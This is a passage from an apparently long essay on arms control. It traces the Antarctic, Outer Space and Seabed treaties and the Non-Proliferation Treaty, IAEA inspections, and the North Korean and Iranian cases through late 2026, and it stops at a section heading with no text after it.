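Schell and Deudney would ask states to give up weapons they already have. Three Cold War treaties instead keep weapons out of places where nobody had yet stationed any: the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971. All three are still in force. The record of the bargaining only partly supports the common explanation that these treaties were easy to conclude because nobody yet had much to give up.

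### Setting claims aside in Antarctica

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, but each held that it had what the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) calls a "basis of claim." An American policy paper printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* noted that the Falkland Islands dispute worsened Argentina's quarrel with Britain, and that the claimants could not agree on any form of international administration. This disagreement ruled out a common owner like the one proposed for uranium in 1946.

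The twelve governments that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty froze the territorial claims. Under Article IV, as published in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a country that signs does not renounce its claim or its basis for one, and it does not have to recognize any other country's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing that anyone does in Antarctica counts for or against a claim.

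Suppose Chile builds a research station on land that Britain also claims. Without the Antarctic Treaty, a long Chilean presence could strengthen Chile's legal case, so Britain would have to protest or send its own people. Under Article IV, the station doesn't affect either country's claim, so Britain can ignore it. The two governments still disagree about who owns the land, but they have much less reason to race to occupy it.

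Schell hoped to freeze the political claims of the Cold War in a similar way. Freezing claims was far easier in Antarctica, which has no permanent population that could overturn the arrangement, as Poles and Czechs later did in Eastern Europe.

### Inspection by rivals

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, maneuvers and the testing of any weapon. Soldiers and military equipment may still support scientific work. Article V bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, and the disposal of radioactive waste.

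Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives the right of inspection to the consultative parties, which are the original twelve and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. Each appoints its own citizens as observers, who may go anywhere on the continent at any time, enter any station, and examine ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. No international agency takes part, and the country being inspected has no right to refuse a visit. Members must also give advance notice of their expeditions, stations and any military personnel they send.

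The planners of 1946 had no hope that inspectors could find signs of illegal intent in a large legal industry. Inspectors in Antarctica have a simpler job because there are only dozens of stations, all of which depend on ships and aircraft for supplies, and any weapon there is illegal whatever its owner intends.

Governments began inspecting Antarctic stations in 1963 and have since averaged about one tour a year, often visiting several stations per tour. Their reports have mostly concerned fuel storage, waste and other environmental matters, and none records a military base or a weapons test. But inspectors reach only a fraction of the stations in any year, and they can't easily tell whether a satellite antenna serves scientists, an army or both. The clean record is therefore good evidence that nobody keeps weapons in Antarctica, but weaker evidence that no station does military work.

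The Antarctic Treaty sets no penalty for a breach. Members in a dispute must consult, and the case goes to the International Court of Justice only if all of them agree. Leaving through the treaty's review process takes at least four years. Since 1991, any consultative party has been able to call a review conference. If a majority at the conference approves an amendment that has not taken effect two years later, a member may give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect two years after that.

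### The quarrel over peaceful explosions

According to *Cold Calculations*, a history of the American role in the Antarctic Treaty, the United States accepted the ban on nuclear explosions although it had hoped to keep the right to set off "peaceful nuclear explosions" in Antarctica for scientific purposes. The continent's neighbors, most of them American allies, feared the explosions would endanger their populations.

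*Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, an American document sent by Phleger, records the positions at a session in early November 1959. Australia and Argentina proposed allowing non-military nuclear explosions after notice to the other parties and consultation with them. The Soviet Union wanted a flat ban, arguing that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, presumably because inspectors would have to decide what a nuclear device was for. It was also willing to leave the subject out of the treaty. Argentina preferred a flat ban too but would have settled for consultation. By the middle of the month, Argentina refused to sign a treaty that did not deal with the issue satisfactorily.

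The final text is close to the Soviet wording, though it allows all the consultative parties to agree on different rules later. The American loss was modest, since the United States could carry out such experiments on its own territory. Still, it gave up an activity it had planned to keep, under pressure from friendly countries as well as the Soviet Union.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

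In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space, according to the history that accompanies the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Article IV of the treaty that followed in 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the earth, on a celestial body or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, maneuvers and the testing of any weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit.

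| | Antarctica | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear weapons | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Military bases and maneuvers | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Testing conventional weapons | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Territorial claims | Frozen | Banned | Banned |
| Inspection | At any time | By arrangement, after notice | None |

The Outer Space Treaty permits long-range missiles because they pass through space without going into orbit. A ban on carrying warheads through space would have covered the main weapons of both superpowers. The treaty also allows conventional weapons to stay in orbit indefinitely.

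The lack of inspections in orbit was deliberate. In 1963 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution against nuclear weapons in space that had no provision for verification, because American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. But tracking a satellite does not reveal what is inside it. *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter in a history of American space policy, describes how senators pressed this point in 1967 and learned that the United States would have no right to check Soviet satellites for bombs, and that the Soviet Union would have no access to American reconnaissance satellites. A mutual right to inspect satellites would have exposed the American reconnaissance satellites as well as any Soviet bombs.

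Cyrus Vance, a senior official, conceded to the senators that the Soviet Union could orbit a small number of nuclear weapons without American knowledge, but argued that so few would not be a significant threat. His argument was reasonable at the time, because each superpower already had hundreds of missiles on the ground and a few warheads in orbit would hardly have changed the balance.

### How much each side gave up

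Much of the record suggests that the Outer Space Treaty was easy to agree on. Bombs in orbit would have been more expensive and less accurate than missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced in 1962 that the United States had no program to build them, in a statement preserved in a document of the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency. When the superpowers exchanged drafts in June 1966, the American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. American negotiators quickly accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any of their plans. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that the treaty would probably lead to more military work in space, including more reconnaissance to watch for cheating.

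Proposals requiring greater sacrifices from the superpowers failed. India called it "disastrous" that the American draft did not cover conventional weapons. President William Tubman of Liberia wanted a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration, when both superpowers were spending heavily to reach the Moon.

Yet the lack of weapons in orbit cannot explain the timing. Nobody had any in 1957 either, when the Soviet Union turned down a Western plan for inspecting space launches. It was then testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch its first satellite. Between 1960 and 1962 it was willing to keep space peaceful only if the United States gave up the foreign bases where it stationed shorter-range missiles. The Western powers refused, because they thought losing the bases would upset the military balance. The Soviet government dropped the condition in 1963, after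 the two sides had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. A ban on orbital bombs was then easier to agree on, because it no longer depended on concessions over weapons the United States already had.

Each government's fears about the other also mattered. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* reports that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political trouble of Soviet bombs circling overhead. Gilpatric said he could think of no greater stimulus to a Soviet program than an American one. In a policy paper published by the U.S. State Department, the only constraint on American military plans for space was to deploy no weapons of mass destruction there as long as the Soviet Union deployed none. The United States was giving up an option it did not much want in return for the Soviet Union giving up one that worried it. Some American generals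 did want that option and had argued for years that the country should control space.

Since at least December 1965, the Soviet Union had been testing a missile that could put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The weapon could approach the United States over Antarctica and avoid the radars that faced north. Its first fully successful flight came two days before the signing of the Outer Space Treaty. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said the weapon did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit, and White House staff added that it would presumably carry warheads only in wartime. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it was a clear violation. The United States thus chose to interpret the ban so that it did not cover the only orbital weapon that either power was far along in developing.

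The hardest bargaining in 1966 was about access. The United States wanted to be able to visit bases on the Moon at any time, as it could in Antarctica, while the Soviet Union would accept visits only "on a basis of reciprocity." American negotiators worried that a country which inspected nobody could refuse all inspectors. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that let one signatory track satellites from its soil to offer the same to all. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that he could not compel other countries to do this, and warned that the two superpowers might end up as the only signatories. The Soviet Union eventually gave up its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits to Moon bases, which neither country had.

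The Seabed Treaty best fits the simple explanation that states give up weapons they have little use for. It bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone, but it does not restrict missile submarines. Because submarines can move and hide, the nuclear powers had little use for launchers fixed to the seabed.

Major powers gave up little by signing the three treaties, partly because the drafters left out whatever a major power was already using. Agreeing before deployment also avoids two problems that troubled the nuclear plans, because no country has to disarm first and no old stockpile can be left out of the inventory. Supporters of a ban on AI systems that nobody has yet built hope for the same advantage. But a ban that is easy to accept early can become hard to keep if the forbidden weapon later turns out to be useful.

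### Weapons in orbit in 2026

Antarctica has stayed free of weapons, and in 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members added a protocol that bans mining. The Outer Space Treaty is under much more strain. It had 115 parties in June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, but two of the most important now accuse each other of turning space into a battlefield.

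In February 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a space-based anti-satellite weapon that would carry a nuclear device and violate the Outer Space Treaty. On 24 April the Security Council voted on a resolution from the United States and Japan that would have affirmed the duty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*). Russia's ambassador called the text "absurd and politicised." The resolution would have added no new obligation, so the veto left the law as it was. The veto did confirm that the Council cannot act against a permanent member, a limit that Baruch had tried to change in 1946.

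Russia proposed a ban on all weapons in space. The UN Security Council rejected it in April and again on 20 May, when the vote was seven for, seven against and one abstention (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*). The United States has long opposed a similar draft treaty from Russia and China because nobody could verify compliance and because the treaty would not cover ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Both objections are sound, but the United States also had its own weapons to protect.

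On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said the United States now has "on-orbit space control weapons." Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, calls this the first such statement by a public official. Meink would not describe the weapons, but Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested they might be jammers, which Russia and China also have. The United States is also developing interceptors that would shoot down missiles from orbit, under its Golden Dome defense program. Leong (2026), in *Pentagon Confirms Secret Space Weapons Are Already Orbiting Earth*, gives 2028 as the target for a working capability. None of these weapons would break Article IV as long as they are conventional. China's foreign ministry responded by urging the United States to stop preparing for war in space, according to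 the Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons 'exposes space hegemony'* (2026).

The nuclear allegation returned in November, when German media reported that Western intelligence agencies expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. The satellite had been in storage near Moscow for years and could be launched within sixty days, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Imprensa alemã acusa Rússia de planejar colocar armas nucleares no espaço* (2026). The German chancellor neither confirmed nor denied the reports. Russia denied them, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026) notes that the reports do not establish that Russia has deployed such a weapon.

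If the satellite exists, Vance's argument of 1967 no longer holds. A few hidden bombs mattered little when they could only add to an attack on cities, but one bomb could disable many of the satellites in low orbit, including those of the country that set it off. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers up, and the radiation damaged satellites. Tracking stations would detect the launch of Sputnik-S but could not show that it carried a warhead. Other governments would have to rely on what their spies had learned before the launch, and they might have no warning time once the satellite was in orbit.

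Russia could lawfully withdraw from the ban on orbital weapons by giving a year's notice. Instead, it has insisted that its space program is peaceful and meets its obligations. If the intelligence is right, Russia apparently still thinks that publicly rejecting the ban would harm its interests, though perhaps not enough to make it comply.

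## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

While the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed keep nuclear weapons out of certain places, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) keeps them away from most governments. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, and almost every country has joined. It leaves mines, reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and relies on inspectors to notice misuse. The NPT is the longest test so far of this method, which the American planners of 1946 rejected.

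### A freeze on the number of nuclear powers

The NPT is meant to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries at its late-1960s level. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. No later test can add a country to the list, so India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by disarming.

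Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or accept them. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share equipment and knowledge.

Article VI is the only part of the treaty that addresses the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. It commits every party to "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets, and no court or committee decides whether the five are complying. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that governments are obliged to conclude such negotiations as well as hold them, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

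Governments disagree about which of these promises comes first. A lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) traces the disagreement to two fears behind the treaty, that the bomb would spread and that the superpowers would continue their arms race. If the fear of spread should guide how the treaty is interpreted, Article IV cannot protect work that brings a country within weeks of a bomb. If the treaty is mainly a trade, non-nuclear countries were promised peaceful technology in return for their restraint, and suppliers have little excuse for withholding any of it. The treaty does not mention enrichment, so Iran can claim a right to enrich uranium and the United States can deny that this right exists.

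Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It has to describe these events to the other parties and the Security Council, but doesn't need anyone's agreement. A country can therefore lawfully build an enrichment industry while a member and then leave.

The treaty was originally guaranteed to last only 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear countries lost much of their bargaining power because the five recognized nuclear states no longer needed their votes to renew it. Any amendment requires the consent of all five.

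### How inspectors account for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A treaty member without nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. The operators then keep accounts of the material. If a store starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 450, it should hold 1,050. Inspectors check the accounts, count the containers, and weigh and sample some of them. If they find only 1,047 kilograms, the other three are called "material unaccounted for." Somebody may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

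Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal the containers they have measured and leave cameras running between visits. If a seal is intact on the next visit, they can assume nobody has opened the container. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." When it is lost, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

The IAEA also needs to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it should notice. Its unit is the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded." The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. An older edition sets the time within which inspectors should detect a sudden diversion in countries where they have not ruled out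 secret nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same in pure chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

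For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the time needed to make bomb parts. A country that removes highly enriched uranium the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready before the next monthly visit, so these visits alone do not guarantee a warning. This worst case assumes that the country has already built and tested a secret workshop and made every other part of the bomb, and someone might notice those preparations.

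The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the American Department of Energy uses four kilograms of plutonium instead of the IAEA's eight. If the agency did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. Measurement error is also a problem at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1 percent uncertainty in measuring that flow comes to 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

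The agency's inspection operation is small. Rafael Grossi, its head, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). That averages fewer than 40 inspectors a day worldwide, while the planners of 1946 thought a single enrichment plant might need 300. The agency needs fewer people partly because it uses seals and cameras and does not try to follow individual scientists.

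### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the NPT, took advantage of this by keeping its records of declared material in reasonable order while secretly running a large program to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the program after the Gulf War of 1991. Some of it was at a research center near Baghdad where they had been visiting other buildings for years.

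The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. These rules make a secret plant easier to find because its suppliers may now appear in some country's declaration.

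The Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 182 countries had full safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. It was still evaluating 63 countries in 2026, according to a June statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. For those countries, it could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

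The five nuclear-weapon states have no comparable duty to accept inspections. They offer selected facilities for inspection and may withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. These inspections give inspectors practice but cannot show how much bomb material a nuclear-weapon state has.

### A shared title and a shared reserve

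Two arrangements provide some of the common ownership that the Atomic Development Authority would have had. The more ambitious on paper is Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957. Article 86 of its treaty makes the community the owner of all enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use in its member states. But Article 87 lets anyone who properly possesses the material use and consume it without limit. Material for military use, including that in French bombs, is exempt.

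A French power company therefore treats its fuel as its own in nearly every way that matters. Euratom's real power comes from its inspectors, its supply agency, which must sign contracts for nuclear material, and the European Commission's authority to penalize companies that break the rules. The Commission can put a company under outside management for up to four months or take its material away. These penalties are stronger than the IAEA's, and they work because European courts and police enforce them against companies. If a member government used its army to seize nuclear material, Euratom would still hold legal title to it but would have no means of recovering it.

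In 2017 the IAEA opened a bank of reactor fuel at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The agency owns up to 90 tons of low-enriched uranium there, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country complying with its safeguards agreement can buy from the bank if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The bank is meant to weaken the argument that every country needs its own enrichment plant in case others refuse to sell.

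The fuel bank takes almost no control from states, since a country can qualify without giving up enrichment. It may reassure a government that only wants electricity, but one reactor load of fuel would not protect a large nuclear industry from a long embargo. A government that also wants the option of a bomb has no reason to find the bank attractive.

### North Korea leaves and South Africa disarms

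North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

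That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. It argued that one day's notice was enough because 89 of the required 90 days had already passed in 1993. NPT members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed no penalty before that year.

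The inspectors caught the discrepancy more than a decade before North Korea's test, but the other governments could not agree on how to respond. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Several governments have since proposed that a country leaving the treaty should return the nuclear equipment it imported as a member, but the parties have not adopted this as a rule.

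South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It had six bombs, took them apart around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed them publicly only in March 1993. No inspector had watched the dismantling, so the agency had to verify it afterward. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much enriched uranium it should have produced, then compared that with the amount they found. South Africa let them go wherever they asked. They concluded that they had no reason to think anything was missing.

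This is only somewhat encouraging for the inventory problem in Deudney's nuclear union. South Africa had one main source of bomb material, a short production history and a government eager for the inspectors to believe it. Russia and the United States have multiple main sources and long production histories.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran is the hardest case the inspectors have faced, partly because so much of its program was open to them. It is a party to the NPT and claims a right to enrich uranium for power stations. The same centrifuges can make bomb material, and most of the work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are the useful isotope 235. To reach 3.67 percent, a common level for reactor fuel, a plant has to remove roughly 810 of the others. Removing another 180 gives 60 percent. From there, removing four more is enough for the 90 percent that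 bomb designers prefer. (These figures leave out losses along the way.)

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material, and run about 5,000 centrifuges. It shipped more than 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia that December, and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year or more, instead of the previous two or three months, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the weapon itself would take additional time.

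The agreement was in effect designed to provide warning time. Limits on Iran's stockpile and centrifuges slowed a breakout, and frequent inspections were supposed to reveal it early. The agreement also had an unusual penalty: any of the other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions by objecting to their continued suspension, and a veto could not block them. Baruch had sought a similar veto-proof penalty in 1946.

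Critics objected that the main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, and that Iran could then lawfully expand enrichment until it needed only weeks, rather than a year, to make enough material for a bomb. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), which defends the 2015 agreement, stresses that Iran was complying at the time. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By May 2025, American intelligence estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough material for a first bomb.

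The critics were right that the limits would not last, but the US withdrawal in 2018 brought the danger they feared forward by several years and made a later agreement harder to reach. *Iran will keep enriched uranium on its territory*, from 1news.az, reports that Iranian diplomats now want a guarantee that the United States will not leave again. It is hard to see how any president could give a guarantee that binds the next one.

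### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day. Attacks on Iranian nuclear sites continued until 24 June and included American strikes on three of them on 22 June (IAEA, 2025). The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month.

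Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented them, and they have never seen the plant. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect it is in tunnels under Isfahan, but that nobody has confirmed the location.

Inspections partly recovered. In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a way to resume them (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to another IAEA statement (2025). But Britain, France and Germany had used the 2015 penalty clause to restore United Nations sanctions, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement after the board passed a further resolution against the country. The sanctions returned without a veto, as the clause's designers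 had intended, but they did not make Iran comply.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, which lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. In June the two sides signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to negotiate over the nuclear program and sanctions, but they didn't make enough progress, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In October Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed even putting the matter on the Council's agenda.

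As of early December 2026, inspectors have access to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, but not to any of the bombed sites. The agency cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent are, or whether they still exist. It has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 60 percent stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. That fits Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, reported in AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but nobody has checked this stock for about eighteen months.

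Iran argues that the attacks made normal safeguards legally untenable, and that inspectors would gather intelligence for further attacks. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the country would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the agency condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

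Iran may well be using the attacks as an excuse, since it was limiting access long before them. Israel also hardly needed the agency to find the main targets, which were no secret. But the fear of inspection isn't absurd, since both attacks came after critical findings by the agency. Inspecting Soviet plants under the 1946 plan would have carried the same risk. Inspection depends on the assumption, unstated in the NPT, that a country is safer if it lets inspectors in.

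The strikes' overall effect is difficult to judge. They stopped enrichment, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). A breakout would probably take longer than the week or so it might have taken before. But inspectors had been at Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025 and could have reported a move toward a bomb within days. Now the first sign of such a move might be a nuclear test. If Iran has a small secret centrifuge plant, the strikes reduced its known enrichment capacity but left its neighbors with less warning of a bomb.

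### Moving the uranium or sharing the plant

The June memorandum would have required Iran at least to dilute its stockpile, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Mixing the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium with natural uranium until it falls to 3.67 percent would produce nearly nine tons of ordinary reactor material. To make a bomb, Iran would then have to enrich the uranium again, which takes far longer than the last step from 60 percent. Sending the stockpile abroad would be safer, since a country that keeps its centrifuges can reverse dilution.

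In September Iran offered to dilute the uranium and then transfer it to a third country, according to sources cited in The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). By November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its security council, was saying Iran would "not remove a single atom" (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026)). Russia is the obvious destination because it took uranium from Iran in 2015, but the Russian government says Washington rejected that option in April, according to Life.ru's *Москва предложила забрать ядерное топливо Ирана, чтобы снять опасения США*.

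Both plans need an honest inventory. In *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026), Grossi said inspectors would first check whether their old seals are intact. That check will resolve little if bombs have crushed the containers or buried them under rubble. If a tenth of the 60 percent material, which is one significant quantity, turned out to be missing, inspectors would have to decide whether it was lost in a collapsed tunnel or hidden in a warehouse.

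A shared enrichment plant would address the industry as well as the stockpile. During talks in the spring of 2025, Oman and others floated a regional consortium in which Iran and Arab states would jointly own a plant and its fuel. The foreign partners' staff would work inside the plant, so cheating would be harder to hide. The talks ran into trouble over where to put it. If the plant were in Iran, the government could expel the partners and keep the centrifuges, a smaller version of the seizure problem of 1946. If it were abroad, Iran would depend on its neighbors for fuel. Iran had already bought into a French enrichment plant in the 1970s, and after the 1979 revolution it never received any of the uranium.

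The most recently reported terms, from a plan by Qatar and Pakistan, would leave ownership with Iran. Iran would enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own soil and dilute its more enriched uranium, perhaps with another country's help, and inspectors would return. In exchange, it would recover $6–9 billion in frozen funds, and the American naval blockade would end (Weiss 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). This resembles the 2015 agreement, but Iran's starting inventory of uranium is much less certain. An earlier Iranian draft would have frozen all enrichment for up to 15 years (i24NEWS, *Iran presents US 3-step plan to move from ceasefire*). A full freeze is more reassuring because any running centrifuge would be a violation.

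Disagreement over the order of steps is again an obstacle. Iran wants the blockade lifted and its money released before it reopens the Strait of Hormuz and discusses its nuclear program, while the United States wants the strait reopened first. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister said talks remained possible if the United States was serious.

### The 2026 review conference and the end of New START

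NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, held in New York in April and May, ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said an important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on this language, while Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its facilities (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

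Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, since one such issue has now blocked agreement at three in a row. That would make agreement easier, but negotiators had already weakened this text by dropping a direct call for American-Russian talks on a new arms treaty and any mention of North Korea's program, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A document that left out Iran too would have contained little about the spread of nuclear weapons. The failure to agree does not change anyone's legal duties.

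New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It was the last binding limit on the two largest arsenals, and the best evidence that the two countries were acting on their commitment under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament negotiations. Inspections had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

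This is part of a longer decline. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* sorts 128 arms-control agreements in an Uppsala University database, dating from 1817 to 2021, by how much oversight they provide. Wan, Tefera and colleagues did this work at a two-day research event in April 2026. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. In others, governments can only consult each other or report on themselves. Governments reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none in the 2000s.

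The figures come from a quick exercise and count every agreement equally, whether it covers the whole world or two neighboring countries. They also measure how often governments sign new agreements, not how much inspection takes place. Most countries that have the Additional Protocol brought it into force after 2000, so inspectors gained access to many more places during the decade that scores zero.

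Wan and colleagues suggest that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. They also write that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to learn of it. The second explanation seems better. Governments that trust each other have less use for inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile bases while each still had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Both wanted to know what the other was doing, and both judged that this mattered more than keeping their own bases hidden.

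### A treaty for a privileged few

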